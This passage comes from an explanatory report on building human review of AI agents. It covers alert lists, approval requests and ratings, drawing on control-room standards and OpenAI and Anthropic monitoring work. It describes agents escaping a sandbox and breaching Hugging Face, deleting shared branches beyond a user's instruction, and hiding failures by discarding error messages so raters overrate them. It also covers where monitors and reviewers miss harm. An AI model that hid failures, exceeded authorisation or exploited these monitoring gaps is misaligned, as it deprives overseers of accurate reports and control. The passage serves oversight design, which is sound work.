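all alerts = 9 + 1,000 = 1,009

Only about one alert in 112 is true. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each alert would need almost 34 hours, and would still miss one of the ten harmful actions because it isn't on the list.

Better detection hardly changes the length of the list. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would raise 1,010 alerts instead of 1,009. Reducing false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would shorten the list to 109 alerts, including the same nine true ones. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the monitor's threshold, but this usually makes the monitor miss more harmful actions.

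Those numbers are illustrative, but cybersecurity analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). They expect the same difficulty with AI agents, because someone still has to review what the automated systems flag.

### What control rooms learned

Control room designers, who call alerts alarms, faced this problem decades ago. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the plant had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind events, and at one point it jammed and lost information.

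Until the printer jammed, every unprinted alarm was still in the queue, but an alarm printed hours late can't help anyone decide what to do now. A reviewer who reads alerts in order and spends two minutes on each falls two and a half hours behind after 75 alerts.

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (YA-711, 2001) gives a rough idea of how many alarms an operator can handle on an offshore oil and gas installation. The last column of the table converts the document's rates into daily totals.

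| Average rate in steady operation | Directorate's assessment | Alarms in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable | More than 1,440 |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding | 720 |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable | 288 |
| Less than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable | Fewer than 144 |

The 1,009 alerts in the example would arrive at an average rate of one every 86 seconds around the clock. A single reviewer clearing them all in an eight-hour shift would have 29 seconds for each. To stay below 144 alerts a day with the same detection rate, the monitor could flag no more than about 0.13 percent of harmless actions.

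The Directorate considers more than 10 alarms a minute during a major upset very likely to make operators abandon the alarm system. Alarm rates for plant operators are only a starting point for AI review. Operators also have a plant to run, so a full-time reviewer might manage more. But an alarm about a full tank takes seconds to understand, whereas an alert about an agent may require the reviewer to read several pages of a trace.

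The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later sponsored the alarm-display experiment in which some operators stopped scrolling through long lists. The researchers combined different degrees of alarm reduction, two ways of treating less important alarms and three kinds of display into eight designs. Each of the six crews worked through 16 simulated scenarios, two with each design.

The crews adapted to all the designs, and their ratings of the designs differed more than their performance did. As with trace layouts, users' preferences alone are a poor guide. With only 12 trials per design, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance. It also tested trained professionals working in pairs, so it is weak evidence that a single reviewer with an unfamiliar queue would adapt as well.

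### Filtering, suppression and shelving

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate distinguishes three ways of taking an alarm off the main list:

| Method | What happens to the alarm | Who or what removes it | Can the operator still find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | It appears nowhere in the system | Rules in the software | No |
| Suppression | It stays off the main displays but remains at a more detailed level | Rules in the software | Yes |
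| Shelving | It moves to a separate list and can't return to the main one until someone takes it off the shelf | The operator | Yes |

The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (NUREG-0700, 2020) defines filtering and suppression in the same way, but notes that other writers use the two words interchangeably. In everyday software, a filter usually hides items until the user switches it off, which is suppression in this sense. Anyone buying an alert system should therefore ask whether users can still retrieve hidden alerts, whatever the vendor calls the feature.

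The Directorate recommends suppression over filtering because an alarm that is useless as a warning may still give operators information about the plant. The NRC accepts filtering only for alarms with no operational significance, such as low pressure at a pump after operators have taken its system out of service. It wants redundant and less important alarms to remain available on request. Filtering is even harder to justify in AI review, since an alert that seems irrelevant may later be evidence in an investigation.

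Suppressing alerts also adds an interface management task, since operators have to retrieve the hidden alerts to see them. The NRC describes an alternative that keeps every alarm on the display and marks its priority, but operators then have to pick out the important alarms by eye.

One useful rule is to suppress alerts that merely follow from an event with its own alert. If an agent loses its network connection and 40 requests then fail, the list needs one row, such as "Connection lost, 40 failed requests suppressed". The count matters because the NRC wants operators to know that the resulting alarms occurred, and warns that people sometimes use them to confirm the supposed cause.

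Another of the Directorate's rules is that an alarm should stay on the display if suppressing it depends on an untrustworthy signal. An AI agent's own explanation is such a signal. If an agent writes that it is carrying out an authorised security test, that message should not remove any alerts, but a test schedule that the agent cannot edit could remove them.

Shelving is meant as a last resort for nuisance alarms that the automatic rules miss. The Directorate suggests recording who shelved an alarm, why, and for how long, with an automatic notice when the time is up. Otherwise an alert may stay shelved long after everyone has forgotten why. The records can also help improve the monitor, because an alert that reviewers shelve every day probably needs a better rule.

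### Signs that the list continues

Alerts that remain on the main list may still be out of view. NUREG-0700 contains criteria that NRC staff use to judge control room designs. They are not legal requirements, and many of the alarm criteria come from an earlier Brookhaven National Laboratory report, *Human factors engineering guidance for the review of advanced alarm systems*. Several transfer easily to a list of AI alerts:

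| Clause | Recommendation for alarms | Counterpart in an alert list |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.2-2 | Enough space for all high-priority alarms at once, even in the worst credible conditions | Rows that only severe alerts can use |
| 4.2.7-1 | Fixed, permanently visible positions for the most important alarms | A counter for each kind of severe alert, always in the same place |
| 4.2.8-1 | Highest-priority alarms first | Severe alerts at the top |
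| 4.2.8-4 | New messages should not make the list scroll | New alerts wait behind a row such as "12 new" until the reviewer loads them |
| 4.2.8-5 | Messages that don't fit go to later pages, with a clear sign that they exist | A row such as "580 more, including 1 severe" |
| 4.3.3-3 | Operators can acknowledge an alarm only when its message is on the screen | No button that dismisses alerts on unopened pages |

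The NRC and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate disagree about how to order alarm lists. The Directorate wants chronological order, but it expects alarms to flood the list during large disturbances, even with suppression. It therefore also requires a separate display where each key alarm has a permanent place. Operators can follow the sequence of events in the list and see the most important alarms on the fixed display. A builder who copies only the chronological list leaves out the display meant to handle floods.

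Displays that give each alarm a fixed position work because operators can scan them quickly and learn which patterns go with which events. The NRC reports that these displays have generally been better than message lists when many alarms are active. However, they take up space even when nothing is wrong, and they have no place for an unforeseen kind of alert. AI review needs a list as well, because nobody can assign a position to every possible kind of misbehavior.

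Cockpits have very little room for messages. US certification rules for large aircraft rank alerts by urgency as warnings, cautions and advisories. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on those rules recommends that the display indicate when alerts don't all fit, and give the number and urgency of those not shown. On Airbus aircraft with a central warning display, a down arrow appears when the messages don't all fit, and the pilots clear messages to see the rest.

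An arrow alone works reasonably well there because the system puts the more urgent warnings first. In a chronological list of AI alerts, the hidden alerts could be of any severity, so the reviewer also needs to know how many there are and how severe the worst one is.

### An example with 600 alerts and 20 rows

Suppose 600 alerts are waiting and the window shows 20 per page, in time order. The most serious alert, about an agent that used a credential taken from another project, is at position 231, on page 12 of 30. A reviewer who works through the list in order and spends two minutes on each alert reaches it after seven hours and 40 minutes.

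The NRC recommends a blank row after every four or five messages to make lists easier to read, but the blank rows also make the list longer. With one after every four alerts, a page holds 16 alerts, and the serious one moves to page 15.

Grouping can bring it to the first screen. The wording and numbers here are illustrative:

| Row | Text | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "600 alerts: 552 active, 41 suppressed, 7 shelved" | – |
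| 2 | "Severe: agent used a credential from another project" | 1 |
| 3 | "Severe: agent turned off logging" | 1 |
| 4 | "High: files deleted outside the working folder" | 14 |
| 5 | "High: test files changed" | 52 |
| 6 | "Medium: network request blocked" | 318 |
| 7 | "Medium: unusually large download" | 47 |
| 8 | "Low: instruction repeated after a refusal" | 96 |
| 9 | "Not in any group" | 23 |
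| 10 | "Suppressed: scheduled security test" | 41 |
| 11 | "Shelved by reviewers" | 7 |
| 12–20 | Free for opening a group | – |
| **Total** | | **600** |

The counts add up to 600, as in the equation for folded lines, so the reviewer knows that every alert is in some row. Row 9 holds the alerts that match none of the builder's categories, which would otherwise disappear. It also deserves more attention than its size suggests, since a new kind of problem will probably appear there first.

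Grouping the 318 blocked requests saves the most space and carries the most risk. If one request had actually succeeded, it would need its own row. The NRC advises against combining alarms that differ in importance, or that call for different actions when the operator cannot readily see which one is active. If alarms share a symbol on a process display, the NRC says the symbol should show the highest priority among them and let the operator open each one.

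Groups can also grow after they have been read. Suppose the reviewer decides the 318 blocked requests are harmless and marks the row as read. When request 319 arrives, the row should become unread again. The NRC calls this reflash and recommends it for shared alarms, because otherwise one acknowledgement silences every later alarm in the group.

A reviewer who opens a few alerts in a group at random will probably miss a single alert that differs from the rest. Software can do better by comparing the alerts and giving any with an unusual destination, user or outcome its own row.

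### Time, severity and monitor score

Builders can sort the rows, or the alerts inside them, in several ways, and each order moves a different kind of alert down the list.

| Order | Best use | Alert that it can bury |
|---|---|---|
| Time, newest first | Following a live incident | An older alert that newer ones push down |
| Time, oldest first | Preventing long waits | A serious alert that has just arrived |
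| Severity | Finding the worst known kinds of harm | An alert that the rules place in too low a class |
| Monitor score | Finding the alerts most likely to be true | An uncertain alert about something disastrous |

Time order preserves the sequence of events, which reviewers need to work out what caused what. But the NRC points out that measurements respond at different speeds, so the first alarm to arrive does not always identify the first thing that went wrong. Monitors also differ in speed, so if one checks each tool call and another checks whole conversations, the alert for a theft may arrive after the alert for a later crash. The list should therefore sort by when the agent acted and show the alert's arrival time separately.

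Severity levels help only if few alerts get the highest one. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate suggests that about 80 percent of alarms should have low priority, 15 percent the next level and 5 percent high priority. Even then, 600 alerts would include 30 with high priority, too many for the window's 20 rows. To follow the NRC's advice on showing all 30 at once, a builder has to enlarge the window, group some of the alerts or make the criteria for high priority stricter.

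Fixed severity classes have the same weakness as fixed event types in a trace, because the importance of an action can depend on the run. The small steps of a long fraud may each be rated low severity, and a list sorted by severity may scatter them across separate pages. Giving each agent its own row, with its alerts in order, can reveal the pattern.

A monitor's score often estimates how likely an alert is to be true, and likelihood is a poor guide to urgency on its own:

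expected harm = probability that the alert is true × harm if it is true

Suppose the monitor assigns a 95 percent probability that an agent broke a formatting rule, with a harm of 1, and a 20 percent probability that another agent deleted a customer database, with a harm of 1,000. Sorting by probability puts the formatting error first, even though its expected harm is 0.95 and the deletion's is 200. Sorting by expected harm corrects the order, but people have to choose the harm values, and a monitor may assign a low probability to a kind of misconduct it has not encountered before.

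A sensible compromise is to put severe alerts first, group the rest by kind, and sort each group by the time of the action. The interface can also reserve one row for the alert that has waited longest, so low-severity alerts don't wait forever. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement with reviewers of AI agents.

### How OpenAI narrows the list before people see it

AI developers now use several monitors in sequence to reduce the number of alerts that reach people. Suppose a second monitor rereads the 1,009 alerts from the first example and keeps 90 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones:

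true alerts kept = 0.90 × 9 = 8.1

false alerts kept = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

The reviewer now gets about 58 alerts, and one in seven is true. But the average number of harmful actions missed each day rises from 1 to 1.9. The result would be worse if the same trick worked on both monitors. The 951 alerts that the second monitor drops should stay in the system, because otherwise they have been filtered out, including almost one true alert a day.

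OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026, describes a three-stage monitoring system. The post followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, classifiers that need little compute first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and are designed to allow some false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence.

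Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that, for sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person. The comparison is useful because a transcript alone may not show what an agent did. The most urgent alerts go to OpenAI's security and training teams.

OpenAI also separates alerts by purpose. Its security investigators, which are AI agents, look for cases that may need intervention, while its alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying. Mixing urgent intrusions and interesting research cases in one queue would make both harder to find. The NRC similarly recommends that instrument faults in power plants go to maintenance staff, but that operators still be told about any fault that could affect their decisions.

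The published results mainly concern how quickly the monitors raise an alert. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident with the new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted OpenAI's security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems in the original incident.

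The replay was a fairly easy test because OpenAI had expanded the monitors after the incident being replayed. Diario TI also notes that the company ran the replay itself, with no published independent validation. A real case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured service, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This single case does not show how long alerts usually wait for review, or how many false alerts the responders had to read that day.

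### Harm that raises no alert

Sorting and grouping alerts can't help reviewers find a harmful action that the monitor never flagged. Having a monitor may even make reviewers less likely to notice the action themselves.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues studied this effect in breast screening in 2004. Twenty readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with the help of a program that marked suspicious areas, and another 19 examined the same sets without it. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers chose many cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly. The readers with the program found a smaller share of the cancers, and the gap was widest for those it had failed to mark correctly.

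The study compared different people, and the program failed far more often than it would in a clinic, so the size of the effect does not carry over to AI review, though the mechanism probably does. A reviewer who sees warning marks beside three steps of a trace may assume the other 40 are safe. One precaution is to hide the marks on some traces until she has recorded her own judgement. This takes more time, so it suits a small sample or the most sensitive runs.

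To look for missed cases, OpenAI sends the AI reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity that passes the first classifiers, according to NDTV Profit. Activity from the company's largest reinforcement learning runs and from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skips the classifiers and goes straight to that reviewer. Diario TI reports that OpenAI takes the sample because it is still assessing whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

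In the first example, 98,991 actions raise no alert, and one of them is harmful. A 5 percent sample contains about 4,950 actions and has a one in 20 chance of including the harmful one. People would need 165 hours to check that sample at two minutes per action, so the company uses an AI reviewer. The sample is more useful for measuring misses than for stopping them. Over 100 days, it would contain about five of the 100 missed actions. If the reviewer recognised all five, multiplying by 20 would give the correct total, but any it failed to recognise would make the estimate too low.

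An alert list can be empty because no monitor was running, and it then looks the same as when the monitors found nothing. According to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged that the Hugging Face incident began during cybersecurity evaluations in which its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active.

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants the main alarm display to be empty when nothing is wrong, so a failure should not produce the same empty screen. The NRC recommends a prompt indication when the alarm system or a major part of it fails. It also suggests considering an alarm for when expected alarms do not appear. In AI review, a builder could run a harmless test action every hour and warn the reviewer if no alert follows. An empty list should also show coverage, for example, "0 alerts, 62,000 of 100,000 actions checked, monitor for evaluations offline since 09:40".

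## Asking for an approval or a rating

After finding the right step or alert, a reviewer often has to decide whether an agent may take an action or rate how well a system did. An approval decision affects one action, while a rating can become training data that shapes later versions. Reviewers make both judgments from what the screen shows, so even a careful person can get them wrong if an important detail is missing.

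### What an approval request has to show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes cases adapted from the company's log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on his own computer.

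A request that read "Delete old branches?" would probably have won his approval, because it repeats his own words. A better request has five parts. The details here are illustrative:

| Part | Text of the request | Mistake it can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The full command, with the names of all 14 branches | Approving a pattern that matches too much |
| Target | "Shared server, project northfield/billing" | Taking the shared copy for a private one |
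| Current state | "3 of the 14 contain work that exists nowhere else. Checked at 10:42." | Assuming that old work is finished work |
| Effect | "Removes the branches for all 9 developers. No undo." | Treating the deletion as reversible |
| Anything cut | "Command complete. 61 change descriptions folded." | Taking an excerpt for the whole |

The request should show branch names in full, as it does paths and amounts. It should also quote the user's instruction beside the action, because many disputes are about whether the user gave permission. Anthropic tested an automated classifier on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and it let 17 percent through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. If the request shows the instruction "clean up old branches" beside an action on a "shared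 server", a reviewer can notice that the user never mentioned the server.

The effect of an action is the hardest part of an approval request to show, because it hasn't happened yet. Some programs offer a trial run that lists the changes without making them. Otherwise the request has to include a prediction and should label it as one. The agent is a poor choice to write that prediction. Anthropic describes agents that believe a resource is only for testing when other people are using it, and such an agent would repeat its mistake in the request.

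Sometimes an agent asks a person to approve an intermediate result instead of an action. Passi and Singh argue that people find these results hard to judge because they can't easily reconstruct how the agent produced them. A researcher in the laboratory they observed checked the analysis with a simple plot of a walking fly's left and right legs. The legs alternate, so if the two lines don't, the analysis has gone wrong. An expert can read the plot in seconds, but it doesn't reveal every error. If the agent's labels are off by one video frame, the lines still alternate even though every label is attached to the wrong moment.

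### What you see is what you sign

A good request protects the reviewer only if the software does exactly what the request showed. In digital signatures, this principle is called "what you see is what you sign". Software computes a signature from the bytes of a file, but the signer sees a page that a program draws from them. If the file contains white text on a white background, she can agree to terms she never saw. The signing program should therefore show her everything the signature covers and sign nothing else.

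An approval system can apply the principle in five steps:

1. Before asking, the software writes out the complete action. It replaces patterns and variables with real values, so "all files ending in .log" becomes a list of files.
2. It builds the request from this record, not from the agent's description of it.
3. It computes a fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if any character changes.
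4. When the reviewer approves, it stores the fingerprint with her decision.
5. Just before running the action, it computes the fingerprint again. If the two differ, it asks again.

The record has to include anything the action will run. The command "python cleanup.py" may start a 300-line file, which the agent could edit after the approval. Anthropic gives its classifier a similar rule. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program. It also treats a chain of commands as one action.

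The situation can also change while the request is waiting. Suppose a colleague adds work to one of the 14 branches at 10:50 and the reviewer approves the deletion at 10:55. If the record includes the version of each branch, the fingerprints will no longer match. The software can't keep some things from changing, such as a price on a website, but the approval can include a limit, for example "buy only if the total is $84 or less". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that now receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private before an upload. A person deciding on these commands needs the same information.

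Standing permissions depart furthest from the principle. A user who sees one harmless command and clicks "don't ask again" may also be approving commands that nobody has written yet. According to the same post, 62 percent of Claude Code users had clicked that option for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. Auto mode, which replaces most prompts with the classifier, ignores rules as broad as one allowing any Python program, because such a rule permits almost anything.

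Requests usually come with the agent's explanation. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When the company left those messages and the tool results in, the classifier did worse on a set of actions that exceeded the user's instructions. That was a test of software, but people also tend to accept flawed work when the reasoning sounds sensible, so the request should show the action first, with the explanation below it or behind a click. This order also helps when someone has worded a harmful request to look routine.

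### How people answer

Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent. Users rejected plans much more often, 39 percent of the time.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. The difference in approval rates between prompts and plans is also hard to interpret. Users may read plans more carefully, but plans also contain more that users might want to change, and rejecting a plan before work starts wastes little work. To judge reviewers, one has to know which requests they should have refused.

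Anthropic arranged this in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The study broke the rule that the displayed action must be the executed one, for good reason: approving the dangerous command never ran it. The published counts imply the following results for the testers and the classifier on the same commands:

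| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, so using both would have caught 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6 percent.

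The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely reason. However, testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, and the post doesn't say how the vendor chose when the dangerous command appeared.

The results may not apply directly to developers at work, because the testers had no data of their own to lose and may have been less careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support a change to its product. Its second comparison, from real use, is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model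 graded the harm.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. They did most of their checking afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sum up the developers' practice as spot-checking and rules of thumb.

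How much the developers checked depended on the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent work freely when building a prototype. Some of their shortcuts are risky. Several developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, although coding agents often abandon planned steps. Approving a plan therefore shouldn't count as approving every action that follows. Others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

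Developers also felt they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. An approval request for a revised version can reduce this work by showing every change since the version the reviewer last saw.

In a study with 48 participants, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four strategies for supervising agents that operate websites. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they could correct the ones they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did not improve correction to the same degree. Whether people stepped in also depended on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement.

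The interviews suggest one reason correction is difficult. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent mid-task did not get it back on track, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. A request with only "approve" and "reject" leaves out the option to restart with new instructions.

### Fewer requests and more thought

If reviewers' attention declines with each prompt, extra prompts can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats this attention as a limited resource and argues that a guard program must limit how much it passes to reviewers. Otherwise an attacker could wear reviewers down by flooding them with requests.

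Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests in a session, with the dangerous ones spread evenly. If the reviewer catches 17 percent of the dangerous requests in the first 50 and 5 percent in the rest, she catches 11 percent overall. Now suppose a filter passes her only ten requests, but those include 90 percent of the dangerous ones:

0.90 × 17 percent ≈ 15 percent

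The reviewer catches more dangerous requests despite the filter's mistakes. The filter helps as long as it passes on more than 11 ÷ 17, or about 65 percent, of the dangerous requests. But 85 percent of the dangerous actions still go ahead, so reducing the number of prompts isn't enough on its own.

A builder can remove approval requests in several ways. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without further checks, because developers can review them later through version control. A classifier checks riskier actions and can block them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

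Another option is to let the agent finish a unit of work and then ask the reviewer about all of it at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this because reviewers can then judge related actions together. It works best for actions that are easy to reverse, since the reviewer sees them only afterwards. A large batch can hide one unusual action among many routine ones, so the unusual one needs its own row, as in a list of alerts.

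For the requests that remain, Mitchell and colleagues want people to think before they can approve, and they describe two methods. In pre-commitment, the reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor her. With a reasoning probe, she answers a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at a high-stakes moment.

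In the branch-deletion example, pre-commitment could mean asking the user which branches he wants to delete before showing him the agent's list of 14. This is practical only if he can answer without redoing the agent's work. A probe works for more kinds of request, but it should have a right answer that he has to read the request to find, such as "Which of these branches contain work that exists nowhere else?" If the probe is "Why do you approve?", he can just answer "looks fine".

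This takes time, which is a reason to save it for a few requests. If each answer takes 30 seconds, answering 100 requests a day takes 50 minutes, while answering five takes 2.5 minutes.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for these methods but do not test them on people who approve agents' actions. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. Reviewers may also learn to type whatever makes the box go away. Written reasons can help a later investigation, but they could also shift blame to someone who never had enough information. Passi and Singh warn that people who are responsible for agents but lack the means to supervise them end up blamed for failures that others helped cause. They also note that a confirmation prompt is often less work for builders to add than a record that helps users understand the agent's actions. A request for reasons is just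 as easy to add, but without such a record reviewers have nothing to base their reasons on.

### Ratings from people who see part of the work

A mistaken approval lets one bad action through, but a mistaken rating can train a model to repeat it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, and training makes the kind of output they prefer more likely. If raters see only part of the work, training favors outputs in which that part looks good.

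Suppose a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and a developer compares two systems over many runs:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 70% | 60% |
| Failures in view | 30% | 20% |
| Failures out of view | 0% | 20% |
| Average rating | 0.70 | 0.72 |

System A's record always shows whether a run succeeded, so the rater gives 1 or 0 and is always right. System B's record shows half of its failures and never proves a success. The rater gives 0 if she sees a failure and 0.9 if she doesn't:

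0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.72

Training on these ratings would favour B, although it fails more often. The rater penalises every failure she can see but deducts too little for those she can't. Of every 80 B runs with no visible failure, 60 succeed, so a rater who knew B's rates would give each of these runs 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. B's average would then be 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, which is its true success rate. B's average exceeds A's once the rater gives these runs more than 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or 0.875.

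Within a single run, B gains as much from hiding a failure as from fixing it, because either one raises the rating from 0 to 0.9. Hiding is often easier. If B hid all of its failures instead of half, its average rating would rise to 0.90 with no improvement in its work. A rater who tracked the hidden share would lower her rating for clean-looking runs as that share grew, and B's average would stay at 0.60.

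### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). The rater in their model sees observations of a run instead of the run itself, and holds beliefs about what probably happened. She judges the run by its expected value under those beliefs. Her errors can go in either direction:

average rating = true value + overestimation − underestimation

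For system B, the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 0.9, which averages 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 over all runs. She underestimates each success by 0.1, which averages 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06:

0.72 = 0.60 + 0.18 − 0.06

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two failures, each relative to a reference system:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the system has a higher average overestimation than the reference and also a higher average rating.
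- **Overjustification:** the system has a lower average underestimation than the reference but also a lower true value.

System B shows deceptive inflation relative to A because its overestimation (0.18) and its rating (0.72) are both higher than A's (0 and 0.70). Neither definition refers to intent, so a system meets the first if training happens to favour behaviour that keeps failures out of the log.

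Overjustification means giving up some usefulness to prove good work to someone who can't see it. Suppose a system succeeds in 80 percent of runs but leaves no proof, so the rater gives each success only 0.7, although it is worth 1. She sees all the failures and gives them 0. The system's average rating is 0.56, but its true value is 0.80. A second system succeeds equally often but adds a long demonstration to each success. The demonstration wastes time worth 0.2 to the user, so each success is worth 0.8, and the rater, who can now see it, gives it 0.8. The second system's average rating and true value are both 0.64. The demonstrations reduce underestimation from 0.24 to 0, but the rater now scores the less useful system higher.

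The paper's main theorem applies when the same run always produces the same observations, the developer treats the ratings as if the rater had seen everything, and training finds the system with the highest possible average rating. Under these conditions, if that system is not actually the best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best one.

If the top-rated system is not the best one, it has a lower true value than the best system but at least as high a rating. By the equation, reviewers must then overestimate it more than the best system, or underestimate it less. Ties aside, more overestimation is deceptive inflation and less underestimation is overjustification. If the top-rated system is also the best one, neither failure has to occur. The theorem does not give the size of the loss, and real training rarely finds the optimum.

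In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent that installs software can add an instruction that discards error messages before they reach the log, so an empty log can have more than one explanation. They represent the rater's reaction by the probability that she suspects a hidden error. If that probability is low, the agent benefits from discarding the messages. An interface can spare her from guessing by adding an omission marker such as "error messages discarded by the agent's command".

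Lang and colleagues also find that a developer who accounts for the rater's limited view can sometimes use the feedback to work out the true value of every run, up to a constant. In other cases, the ambiguity remains however many ratings the developer collects. For instance, a developer can't tell from system B's ratings how many of its clean-looking runs failed, because the rater sees the same thing either way.

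Someone therefore has to open the hidden part of some runs. Suppose the developer fully checks 100 random runs with no visible failure and finds that 75 succeeded. The 95 percent margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, which puts B's true success rate between roughly 53 and 67 percent. That's precise enough to rank B below A. A rating form can help identify runs to check if it offers the answer "cannot tell" and stores what was on the rater's screen.

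Mitchell and colleagues extend the concern to approvals and tired raters. A failure that is displayed but unread affects the rating in the same way as a hidden one. They argue that if developers count quick approvals as evidence of success, training can favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which then make careful review less likely. They do not measure this possible feedback loop. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but it does not show that ratings caused the behaviour.

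Approvals could be poor training data. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so a developer who treated each approval as a good rating would have labelled 86 percent of those commands as good behaviour. Anthropic's post does not say that the company trains models this way. A developer who wants to train on approvals could start with those where the reviewer opened the evidence or correctly answered a question about it, and leave out those that took only a second.

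## Testing an interface for hidden content

An interface can still lose content after its builder adds omission markers, coverage lists and alert counters. A marker that works in a demonstration may disappear in a narrower window, and reviewers may ignore a marker that is always visible. Software can check whether markers have disappeared, but finding out whether anyone uses them requires a test with people.

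*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) names three conditions for monitoring an AI system successfully: the relevant information has to be available, the overseer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. The paper presents a framework and no experiment, but it suggests testing the conditions in that order, because reviewers can't notice a line that never reaches the screen.

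### Tests that need no people

An automated test starts with known material in which every item carries a unique code, such as 00407 for line 407. The test displays the material, reads the visible codes, then opens every marker and collects the codes behind it. If a code appears in neither place, the interface must count that item as unavailable.

```
for width, height in [(40, 15), (80, 24), (100, 50), (200, 80)]:
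    for case in test_cases:
        sent = codes in the original material
        screen = display(case, width, height)
        shown = codes fully visible on screen
        folded = empty set
        for marker in screen.markers:
            found = codes behind marker, including nested folds
            assert marker.count == size(found)
            folded = folded + found
        assert shown and folded have no code in common
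        missing = sent - shown - folded
        assert screen.unavailable_count == size(missing)
```

This test lets software check the equation for shown, folded and unavailable lines. It compares codes instead of relying on totals because errors can cancel out in a total. For example, a viewer that repeats line 212 and drops line 213 still reports the correct total of 1,000 lines.

The codes in "sent" have to come from the original material, before any tool can cut it. The test has to read the visible codes from a screenshot or from the terminal's record of the characters on display. A web page's underlying text can include words that the layout has clipped or drawn in white on white, so a test that reads that text would count them as visible even though no reviewer can see them.

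The inputs should be worse than anything the builder expects in normal use:

| Input | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
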